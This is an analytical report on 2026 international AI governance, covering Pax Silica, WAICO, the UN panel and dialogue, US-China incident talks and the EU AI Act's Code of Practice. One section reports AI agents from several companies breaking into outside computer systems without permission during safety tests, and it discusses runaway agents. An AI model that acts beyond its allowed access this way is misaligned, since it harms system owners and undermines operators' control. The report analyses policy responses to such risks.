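On 15 November the United States tried to turn the alliance into a wider economic security pact by signing the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. In the text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories declare that economic security is fundamental to national security and that they will together protect "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure". They define the technologies to include goods, software and knowledge whose theft or misuse could give a hostile actor a serious advantage, and the infrastructure to include the ports, networks and energy systems that AI supply chains depend on.

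No EU country signed the declaration. Three days earlier, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported three European concerns: vague definitions, the American term "superintelligence" and risks to the EU's freedom to regulate. The first has some basis in the signed text, because a technology can count as sensitive if its misuse "could pose significant risks" to economic security, a definition that might cover much of the industry. A footnote addresses the second by explaining that some participants use "super intelligence" to mean AI. The third is harder to settle because, although the declaration contains no request to change AI laws, it sets up a forum in which the United States could press others to change theirs.

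These objections may not fully explain Europe's absence. The State Department called the event a "Founders Retreat", and the ten signatories are the seven founders plus Qatar, the UAE and India, which all joined soon after the launch. Argentina and the Philippines, which are also members, didn't sign either.

#### What the working groups will cover

The State Department proposed five working groups to carry out the declaration:

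- pro-innovation policy frameworks;
- the use of AI in key sectors;
- cooperation on AI supply chains;
- "safe harbors" and supply-chain security hubs;
- AI security and resilience.

None of the five is explicitly about safety standards. The last comes closest, but the early discussions suggest that "security" means protecting AI from attackers more than protecting people from AI. WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026), from the UAE's state news agency, describes talks with a cybersecurity company on securing models and with a tunnelling company on making infrastructure resilient. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* similarly describes the groups' task as protecting technology and infrastructure and preventing leaks of technical knowledge.

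The security group could still write a safety standard. Criminals who steal a model can remove its safeguards, and a common specification for protecting models from theft would limit that risk. It would not show what a model can do when its owner uses it. The governments discussed what the groups might deliver over the following six months, so the first results could appear around May 2027.

The group on policy frameworks may have a larger effect on safety standards, by discouraging them. If it agreed that "pro-innovation" rules exclude mandatory testing before release, members would find it harder to give a shared test legal force, though they could still use the test voluntarily.

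### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July 2025. Basu (2026) noted in *China's Pivot on Global AI* that the proposal gave few administrative details but signalled China's intention to shape the institutions that govern AI. President Xi Jinping also promoted the proposal at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2025.

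Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Eight more signed later, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), written for a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. The 37 include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa, Kenya, Vietnam and Serbia. No EU or G7 country has signed.

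#### What the agreement allows

Unlike Pax Silica, WAICO has technical standards among its official functions. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, goes through the WAICO agreement article by article. The organisation's functions are to match countries that need AI technology with countries that can supply it, build skills, and encourage open-source development. They also include aligning members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, promoting interoperability, and supporting the UN's work. WAICO deals only with civilian AI.

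"Aligning" standards could mean writing new ones, or persuading members to adopt texts from ISO or from Chinese committees. The agreement sets out how decisions are made but doesn't create a committee of engineers, although the council may set up subsidiary bodies. Decisions normally need consensus. If members can't reach it, two thirds of those present and voting can decide, provided at least two thirds of all members attend.

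With 29 members, 20 would have to attend, and 14 could carry a decision if all 20 voted. With all 37 signatories as members, the numbers rise to 25 and 17. Even fewer members could make decisions at first, because the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Two members would then form a quorum, and if one abstained the other might be able to decide alone. Magliveras warns that the organisation's future will be in doubt if ratifications don't increase well beyond three.

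Most of WAICO's money is meant to come from its members, on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, but it may also accept funds from companies and individuals with the council's approval. These outside funds could help WAICO hire the staff needed to write a testing standard, but they could also allow an AI developer to pay for the body that writes the test. The agreement tries to limit this risk by barring contributions that distort WAICO's purposes.

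#### Doubts about its substance

Tanner and colleagues report that some specialists, speaking anonymously at a July discussion, saw WAICO as an exercise in "optics" without clear commitments. They also thought that few African countries had taken part, which is incorrect, since ten of the 29 founders and 13 of the 37 signatories were African states.

In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Veronika Blablová calls WAICO an "institutionalized container" for work that China already does with individual countries. She thinks it may be more useful to China for gathering support for Chinese positions at the UN and opening markets for Chinese AI than for writing principles. She also thinks WAICO could improve safety by encouraging stricter testing as Chinese models spread. Studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to trick into giving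 harmful answers than comparable Western ones.

Basu also expects China to use WAICO to coordinate positions before UN debates. Such coordination could matter more in SC 42. To block a draft in a full vote of that committee's participating members, China would need 12 partners willing to vote with it, even against their own engineers' advice. There is no evidence so far that WAICO members have done this.

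China's most specific recent proposal on shared testing came at a Geneva summit run by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, rather than through WAICO. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, launched an initiative there in July to pool methods and resources for evaluating general-purpose models. Western laboratories can join work at a UN agency more easily than work at WAICO, which their governments have declined to join.

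### The United Nations

The UN can bring nearly every government into one discussion, which neither the United States nor China can do. It has two new AI bodies: the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss how to respond to it.

The panel has 40 members and two co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Its first report, presented in July 2026, found that AI agents' ability to complete software tasks was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control them lagged behind. It also found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. A standards committee can therefore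 use the findings to decide which risks to test for, but the panel won't recommend what score a model should reach.

#### What governments asked for in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, after six months of consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first. The other groups included companies, researchers and civil society, and most of them ranked safety first.

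Most UN members have no frontier developer to regulate, and many have no laboratory that could check a foreign model, so ranking capacity above safety doesn't show that their governments are indifferent to safety. A health ministry deciding whether to buy a diagnostic chatbot, for example, needs trained staff before it can use any testing standard. Officials and researchers may also have been asking for some of the same things under different headings.

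But the ranking does help explain which governments join which group. The Paris Call concentrates on extreme risks and has one African signatory, Sierra Leone, while WAICO puts capacity-building first and has 13. Governments with few experts have a practical reason to prefer the group that offers training. If the countries that want safety standards also offered laboratories and training, they would probably attract more of these governments.

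Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister, and Rebecca Finlay co-led the Geneva discussions on safety. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), they propose connecting the two aims through a common reference baseline, which the UN would assemble from existing texts, including the G7 code, the Seoul commitments, and ISO and NIST standards. Countries could then see what others already require and build on it. The baseline would avoid a new negotiation over every term, although someone would still have to choose between texts that conflict. They also want a trust fund so that poorer countries can attend. Governments have agreed to only one more session of the Dialogue so far, in New York in May 2027.

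#### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

At the General Assembly in September, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework to manage AI risks with independent oversight. In the same debate, President Trump ruled out American support for any "globalist scheme" to govern AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

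The next day, France held a high-level meeting of the Security Council on AI and international security. The outside experts made the most specific requests for standards. Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what models can do and how dangerous they are. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for common testing standards and a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

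Governments agreed much less about who should act:

| Government | Position at the meeting |
|---|---|
| United States | No global regulator; each government builds its own expertise and shares good practice |
| Russia | States decide nationally how people keep control of AI; any dialogue is between governments and works by consensus |
| China | Stronger regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders |
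| France | Common rules within the UN |
| United Kingdom | Rigorous testing, more openness from companies and one global set of principles and standards |

Xinhua's Chinese-language report is the source for the Russian and French positions, and the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the source for the British one.

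These positions don't follow the membership of the two groupings. The United States leads Pax Silica and Russia is a founder of WAICO, but both want control of AI to stay with national governments. France and China both spoke for stronger international arrangements, though they may want very different ones. The United States and Russia can each veto a Security Council resolution, so the Council is unlikely to adopt a safety standard even if most of its members want one.

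One speaker in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions instead of writing new frameworks. This modest role suits the subject, because UN diplomats are poorly placed to decide technical details such as how many attempts a model should get at a hacking task. They don't need to decide these details if they can agree to refer to a text that engineers have already written.

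### Why states join more than one grouping

Governments rarely treat these groups as alternatives. The United States is absent from the Paris Call, but at least six of the nine governments behind it have also signed a US-led text. Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom belong to Pax Silica, and Bahrain signed its June statement.

| Country | Pax Silica | San Francisco Declaration | WAICO | Paris Call |
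|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| India | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kenya | No | No | Yes | No |
| Kazakhstan | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Japan gets different things from the San Francisco Declaration and the Paris Call. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs presented the launch of Pax Silica as a matter of economic security, a pressing concern for a country that imports most of its energy and minerals. The Paris Call offers Japan shared evidence about dangerous models, which it can use without giving up its own lightly enforced AI law. Japan and the United Kingdom are the only governments in both groups, so they are well placed to warn each group if its technical work starts to conflict with the other's.

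*India* has joined the American economic projects but not the Chinese-led organisation, WAICO, although it belongs to the BRICS group with China, Russia, Brazil and South Africa. Pax Silica gives it a chance to attract chip and data-centre investment. Tanner and colleagues report that many signatories also want reassurance that they will keep access to American frontier models, after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. Asia Times reports that Beijing plans cooperation centres aimed at regional groups and BRICS, so India might still be able to get some Chinese help through one without joining WAICO.

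The *United Arab Emirates* needs American chips for its data centres and wants foreign customers to trust the AI that runs on them. It attended the launch of Pax Silica as a guest and signed later. In an editorial, the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National discusses the San Francisco Declaration alongside two other commitments: a declaration on protecting children from untested models, which the UAE signed in Paris the week before, and its membership of the Hiroshima process's Friends Group. The newspaper argues that AI raises too many kinds of problem for one agreement to cover. Separate commitments also suit the UAE because it can show concern about safety without accepting a foreign inspector.

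Kenya has perhaps the widest range of partners of any African state. It helped found WAICO in July, a month after France had invited it to the G7 summit in Evian. It also helped found the network of government testing bodies now called NAAIMES, in which the United States takes part. Kenya can expect training and technology from China, and a hearing for its views and some access to testing expertise from the G7 and NAAIMES. Its government has few AI specialists compared with Japan's, so officials who attend meetings in Shanghai or Evian have less time to build a laboratory at home.

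Basu argued in May that developing countries were open to working with several powers and should not have to choose between them. He also wrote that they had not endorsed Beijing's new institutions, a claim that the July signing made outdated. But Kenya and Brazil joined WAICO and kept their Western partnerships, which fits his broader point.

Countries can easily belong to several groups while none of them demands much, but this will get harder if promises become obligations. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO three weeks later, so it has promised one group to protect sensitive technology and the other to help spread AI technology. It can do both as long as nobody specifies which technologies it may share with whom. The San Francisco Declaration moves towards specifying that, and Kazakhstan has not signed it.

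### Are there two standards blocs?

The membership lists give some support to the claim that the world is dividing. After the June summit, Pax Silica had 24 signatories (23 states and the EU), and Kazakhstan is the only one also in WAICO. If the 23 states and WAICO's 37 had joined at random from the UN's 193 members, about four would be in both. Tanner and colleagues report a concern that the two organisations together will encourage people to see AI governance as a contest between two sides. China's foreign ministry similarly complained of "exclusive groupings" in response to the San Francisco Declaration, according to Sean Tseng of The Epoch Times.

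However, about 112 of the UN's 193 members, or 58%, had joined neither group by the summer of 2026, even if all 27 EU states are counted as members of Pax Silica. Many of these countries are small, but they include Canada, a G7 member, as well as Mexico, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia.

The claim is weakest on standards themselves. Neither group has issued a safety test that its members must use, and neither forbids members from using the other's tests. Members of each group also disagree about regulation. Pax Silica includes the EU and South Korea, which have binding AI laws, and the United States, which opposes such laws at home and abroad. WAICO includes Vietnam, which has a comprehensive AI law, and countries that have no AI law. American and Chinese experts still write standards together in SC 42.

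The division is therefore between two sets of economic and political partners. It has not so far produced separate safety standards, but it could. AI agents are a likely starting point, because no settled international standard exists for them and both the United States and China want to write the first. Tanner and colleagues report a discussion in which participants thought the two countries might split on agents. If Pax Silica's security group wrote a specification for agents and Washington supplied its best models only to countries that adopted it, members would have a strong reason to comply whatever SC 42 decided.

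A Chinese-led bloc could develop more gradually, through training. Michael Caster of the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19, writing for CEIAS, argues that institutions can shape what counts as good practice by training officials, convening governments and building lasting networks. An official who learns to evaluate models with Chinese tests may later write those tests into her ministry's purchasing rules, without a vote in WAICO's council. China has promised developing countries 5,000 AI training and research places over five years. That is about 1,000 a year across all AI subjects, so far fewer people will learn safety testing. But in a country with few AI specialists, two or three of them could decide which test the government uses.

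## What the United States and China can agree on as rivals

The United States and China lead separate groupings, but in 2026 they also dealt with each other directly on AI. Their presidents met in May, September and November, and agreed that the two countries would warn each other about serious AI incidents. Neither country has said publicly what makes an incident serious.

### The least that rivals can agree

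A minimum agreement between rivals covers a danger both face, reveals little about either side's technology and leaves them free to compete. In 1972, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules and signals to stop their warships from colliding. Neither had to build fewer ships or reveal where its submarines were.

For AI, there are at least four possible arrangements, and they ask for very different amounts of information and trust.

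| Arrangement | What it settles | What each side reveals | What each side has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common definition | Which events count as serious AI incidents | Almost nothing | Very little, since both can read the wording |
| Incident channel | Who warns whom, and how | That an incident has happened | That the other will answer honestly and not exploit the warning |
| Common test | Tasks, conditions and scoring | The method, and perhaps tasks and results | That the other will not train its models on the tasks |
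| Limit on development | How large or capable a model may be | Enough about chips and data centres to allow checks | That the other is not building a stronger model in secret |

The two governments started with a channel for reporting incidents, although agreeing on a definition of an incident would have required less of them. Officials can use the channel without a definition by relying on their own judgement. But if Washington then hears nothing from Beijing for six months, it can't tell whether China had no incidents or had several and thought them too small to report.

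Governments could limit what a common test reveals by agreeing on how many attempts a model gets at each task without exchanging the tasks themselves. The tasks are the sensitive part because a good test of whether a model can help build a weapon contains knowledge about building one, and a set of hacking tasks shows which attacks a government worries about.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The first formal talks between American and Chinese officials, held in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) cites four attendees who said the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical. The Chinese side soon turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability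 as a trap.

That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports that this was the first time China had said so. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the White House and the Chinese government both included the point in their written accounts.

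The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, US officials told the Los Angeles Times that they were exploring an emergency channel for AI. During the visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on AI safety, according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) was vaguer, promising a relationship of "strategic stability". Fudan University (2026) wrote that the summit had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic dialogue.

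After meeting China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September, Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*, notes that China's state news agency mentioned only issues "relating to AI". A few days later, in a statement that Wallstreetcn carried, China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. Because the officials in these consultations also negotiate tariffs, a trade dispute could delay work on AI incidents. In addition, neither Bessent nor He runs a body that tests models.

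Both governments announced the channel after Xi's visit to Washington later that week. The White House promised a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" and another meeting by November, as Berkowitz (2026) describes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's foreign ministry announced much the same in a one-page statement, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", though Chinese state media were still writing "artificial intelligence" in English two months later.

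The presidents sounded further apart. Xi said at the White House that AI must always stay under human control, while Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*.

#### What the November meetings added

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him adding that they should have "no illusions" about their differences. His statement was the closest either government had come to proposing a common test. But the channel they had agreed on in September was still not working in mid-November, and officials were relying mostly on direct contact, according to a Reuters report cited in VOA's *US, nine partners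 sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced an understanding on military AI, and Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these guardrails would contain or when the two countries would negotiate them.

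| Subject | American announcement | Nearest Chinese statement | Still undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | White House fact sheet, September | Foreign ministry statement, September | Which incidents count, and what a warning contains |
| Exchange of testing practice | Bessent, 10 November | Xi's general call for coordination on AI safety risks | Which methods, and who exchanges them |
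| Humans in major military decisions | Bessent, 20 November | Xi's call to keep AI under human control | "Major", how much human involvement, any checks |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump, 20 November | The same general calls | Everything |

The military understanding could be the most important item in the table, but it is poorly documented. No written statement after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that China's foreign ministry reported only that the two countries should prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control, without mentioning specific limits on military systems. Only one side described the Shenzhen promise. It covered far more than the promise both governments had put in writing two years earlier, which concerned only the decision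 to use nuclear weapons.

Bessent's wording leaves the scope unclear. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first says humans should be involved in "any" military decisions AI makes, then that AI should not act alone in "major" ones. A system that shoots down incoming missiles within seconds would break the first rule but might satisfy the second. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. Even a strict rule might achieve little. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that, without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

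The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next AI dialogue would take place on 27 November. By early December, neither government appeared to have said publicly whether it did. Officials can do useful technical work without announcing it, but other countries can't build on a definition or test they haven't seen. Trump and Xi may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

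### Chips and the American lead

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips. Export rules already stopped these companies from buying the best chips, but they could still rent time on them in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the new rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

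The presidents met anyway. Export controls had pushed AI safety off the agenda in Geneva, so their meeting is some evidence that a modest safety agreement can survive a dispute over chips. It isn't strong evidence, because both governments also wanted to protect a trade truce that was due to expire in January.

In May Bessent told CNBC that the United States could hold AI talks with China because America was ahead. In November he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

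The November claim is partly right, because a defender with a better model can find software weaknesses before an attacker with a weaker one. How much this helps depends on how fast people fix the weaknesses. If American models are a year ahead but a water company takes two years to install a fix, the weakness will still be there when Chinese models can find it. The lead also doesn't prevent accidents with America's own models.

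The May claim makes negotiation harder, because if the United States will only talk while it is ahead, China has good reason to suspect that any agreement is meant to keep it behind. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A country in that position is unlikely to accept a limit on development. But it would want to know about a runaway agent in its hospitals whichever country was ahead, so an incident channel is easier to agree on.

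### Does rivalry rule out shared standards?

The case that it does has four premises:

1. The United States and China are competing to lead in AI.
2. A country helps its rival by revealing information or by slowing down.
3. A shared safety standard requires countries to do one or the other.
4. Neither government trusts the other enough to pay that price.

I would accept the first without argument if this were a matter of opinion, but both governments say it openly.

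The second premise holds for model weights and training methods, but a warning about an accident can help both countries. If an American AI agent is running out of control in a Chinese power company's network, the United States loses no advantage by telling China, and the warning lowers the risk that China will treat the accident as an attack.

The third premise is true for a limit on development and partly true for a common test, depending on what the governments exchange. It is false for definitions, because American and Chinese experts already write them together in SC 42 without handing over any model.

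There is plenty of evidence for the fourth premise. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that shortly before the May summit, the White House accused Chinese entities in a memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American frontier AI. But the premise treats trust as something governments either have or lack, and agreeing on a definition takes far less trust than agreeing on a limit. The argument therefore holds against limits on development but not against more modest arrangements such as shared definitions.

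#### How similar are the two countries' fears?

A standard also requires both governments to recognise the same danger. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) argues that policymakers in both countries, and in several others, worry about the same four risks: cyberattacks on critical systems, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI systems that their operators can't control.

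The two countries' documents overlap most on weapons and cyberattacks. They overlap less on loss of control over AI, which China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* covers but Trump's June order on frontier models does not.

Manipulation is the weakest of the four as a basis for agreement, although GCSP presents all of them as undisputed. Chinese regulators restrict content that threatens state power, and the Trump administration has told NIST to remove references to misinformation from its risk framework. The two governments might both object to a foreign propaganda campaign, but they would struggle to agree on a test for identifying one.

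GCSP also sees agreement on which models deserve extra scrutiny. It says South Korea's law, China's framework and a draft bill in the US Congress all set thresholds near 10²⁶ operations, the total arithmetic used to train a model. Rivals can easily share such a threshold because it reveals nothing about how their models work. However, the US bill is only a draft, not policy, and a model below the threshold can still cause an incident if somebody gives it access it shouldn't have.

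### What the agent incidents changed

In 2026, AI agents from several American companies got into outside computer systems without permission. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reported cases during safety tests, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* says some of the systems belonged to governments, including those of Australia and the United States.

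These incidents did not produce common standards, which suggests that a shared scare is not enough. They were recent and public, and they involved the kind of behaviour that Chinese officials had called theoretical in 2024. They still seem to have shaped the talks. 星島日報's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reports that the planned hotline was meant to help the two sides agree on major risks such as out-of-control agents.

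But the incidents weren't the only cause, since American officials were already exploring a channel in May because of Mythos. The change in China's position may also be smaller than it looks. Chinese standards officials published their warning about loss of control in September 2024, only four months after the Geneva talks. Some Chinese officials evidently took the danger seriously while the country's diplomats, perhaps suspecting a trap, were dismissing it.

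The scare led to meetings and a promise to communicate, but no public definition, threshold or reporting form. The US accord with AI companies at least specified a subject and deadlines. A government can settle such details faster with six domestic companies than with a rival government.

The experience was also one-sided, because all four companies are American. Chinese agents may have behaved better, or Chinese companies may have reported less. A common reporting rule would help show which.

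Specialists disagree about what should trigger a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested to VOA that one trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If agents broke into foreign systems 200 times a year and caused serious harm twice, Triolo's trigger would produce 200 warnings, most of them about intrusions that caused no serious harm, while Chan's would produce two, both after the damage had begun.

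Governments can't simply copy a definition from domestic law. GCSP's proposed list of critical incidents includes the theft of model weights. A company should report such a theft to its own government, but the United States would be unlikely to report one to China if it suspected China of committing it.

### A Chinese model and an American power cut

Suppose a Chinese company releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Three months later, somebody uses it to operate an agent on rented servers in a third country. The agent gets into the control system of an American electricity company, and 40,000 homes lose power for nine hours. Investigators identify the model within a day but don't know who was running it. It could have been a criminal, a careless researcher or a Chinese intelligence agency.

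The United States has to decide how much to tell a government it partly suspects, and China has to decide whether to help, knowing that the United States might use any admission to justify more chip restrictions. But nobody can recall the model, and the next person to misuse it could attack a Chinese power company, so both governments gain from sharing some of what they know.

| Information | Who has it | Should they share it? |
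|---|---|---|
| Time and effects of the power cut | United States | Yes; they are already public |
| Name and version of the model | United States | Yes, so that China can protect its own grid |
| The weakness the agent used | United States | Only after the company has repaired it |
| How investigators identified the model | United States | No, if it would expose intelligence methods |
| Similar incidents in China | China | Yes; they would make an accident or ordinary crime more likely |
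| The developer's safety tests | China | Probably; anyone can test an open model, though the results may show that the developer knew of the danger |

American officials could learn more from China's response if both governments had already agreed on a rule for replying. Suppose the officials initially see a 30% chance that the Chinese state was responsible, and both governments have promised a specific answer within a day. An innocent government might keep that promise 80% of the time and a guilty one 20%. An answer would then lower the officials' estimate to about 10%, and silence would raise it to about 63%.

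Without that promise, an innocent government might answer only 30% of the time, because its officials would not know who had permission to speak. If a guilty one still answered 20% of the time, Washington would learn little, because an answer would lower its suspicion only to about 22% and silence would raise it only to about 33%.

Under this rule, an innocent government that was merely slow would look guilty. The two sides could reduce that risk by requiring a simple acknowledgement within hours and allowing longer for the facts. GCSP suggests about 72 hours for reporting critical incidents, which might suit the second stage. Even then, the arrangement depends on officials answering each other. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

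If an American company's agent had cut the power in a Chinese city instead, Washington might not have known enough to send a warning. Triolo argues that both governments first need domestic rules that require large AI companies to report serious incidents. California has such a rule, according to GCSP, but the federal accord with AI companies is voluntary.

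## Whether large markets and control of access set standards without agreement

A government can spread a standard without negotiating it. If its market is large enough, foreign companies will follow its rules to sell there, and may then find it easier to follow them everywhere. A government whose companies build the best models can also exert power by deciding who gets those models and when. The EU relies mainly on its market, while the United States used its control of access in June 2026.

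### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the EU's power to regulate world markets on its own. Companies change a product to sell it in Europe, then sell the same version elsewhere because making two would cost more.

People also use the term for governments copying EU laws, which Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* treats as a separate process, giving Chile as an example. If a developer applies a European safeguard worldwide, a user in Santiago gets a safer model but has no regulator to complain to, and the developer can remove the safeguard at any time. If Chile passes its own law, she has a regulator, though it may lack the engineers to examine the model.

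Bradford's theory has five conditions.

| Condition | What it means | Does it hold for frontier models? |
|---|---|---|
| Large market | Companies lose too much by staying out | Yes |
| Regulatory capacity | The regulator has the skills and powers to enforce its rules | Partly |
| Strict rules | A product that meets them usually meets other countries' rules too | On procedure more than on results |
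| Inelastic target | Companies can't escape the rules by moving | For models on sale in Europe |
| Non-divisibility | One version for every country is cheaper than several | For training, but much less for access and paperwork |

Market size is the easiest condition to check. Encompass' *Ignore the nay sayers Brussels will continue to rule the tech world* puts Europe's share of global services imports at about 30% and of big technology companies' revenue at about a quarter. The AI Act's maximum fine for model providers is 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. A company that earned a quarter of its revenue in Europe would lose revenue worth about eight times the 3% fine each year it stayed out. AI developers may earn a smaller share there, but most would still lose more by leaving than by paying the fine.

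The EU's regulatory capacity is less certain. The AI Office can demand documents, test models and order changes, but it depends heavily on what developers tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which AI safety groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results for itself.

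The Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes that a Brussels effect is impossible unless the EU's rules are tougher than other countries' in at least some respect. The EU's rules are tougher on what developers must assess and document, but they contain much less about how dangerous a model is allowed to be.

An inelastic target is one that cannot easily leave. Investors can move money out of a strictly regulated financial centre, but European customers stay in Europe, so a developer that trains its models in Texas has to follow European rules to reach them. It can still withhold a particular model, as Meta did in 2024 when its licence for the versions of Llama 3.2 that handle images excluded companies and individuals based in the EU.

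That example also shows the limits of non-divisibility. Training a frontier model is so expensive that hardly any developer would train a separate one for Europe, so safeguards built in during training reach users everywhere. But a developer can cheaply switch off a feature in one country, limit a model to chosen customers or write a report for a single regulator. European rules on how to train a model are therefore more likely to spread than rules on what to report.

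### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The best test of the Brussels effect on frontier models is the Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote to help developers comply with the AI Act and which was published on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the one on safety and security is only for the few providers of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

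A developer that follows the safety chapter has to:

1. write a framework that defines which levels of risk it will accept and what it will do as a model approaches them;
2. assess each model for risks of large-scale harm, including help with weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control;
3. add safeguards, or hold the model back, if the risks are unacceptable;
4. protect the model's weights from theft;
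5. send the AI Office a report on each model, normally with evidence from independent evaluators;
6. monitor the model after release and report serious incidents.

Under the Code, as under ISO/IEC 42001, each developer sets its own acceptable level of risk. Two companies can run similar tests, choose different limits and both comply. The Code could therefore make companies' procedures similar long before it makes their models equally safe.

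#### Who signed

The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and made demands that went beyond the Act. None of the leading Chinese developers is on the list.

xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions overreach. This suggests that the safety chapter is easy for a developer to accept, either because xAI already did much of what it requires or because it leaves so much to the company's judgement.

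Refusing to sign does not exempt a company from the law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that non-signatories have to demonstrate compliance by other means. They give up the legal certainty that signatories get, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025).

#### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over model providers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal questions later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of questions. One, sent to developers, covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

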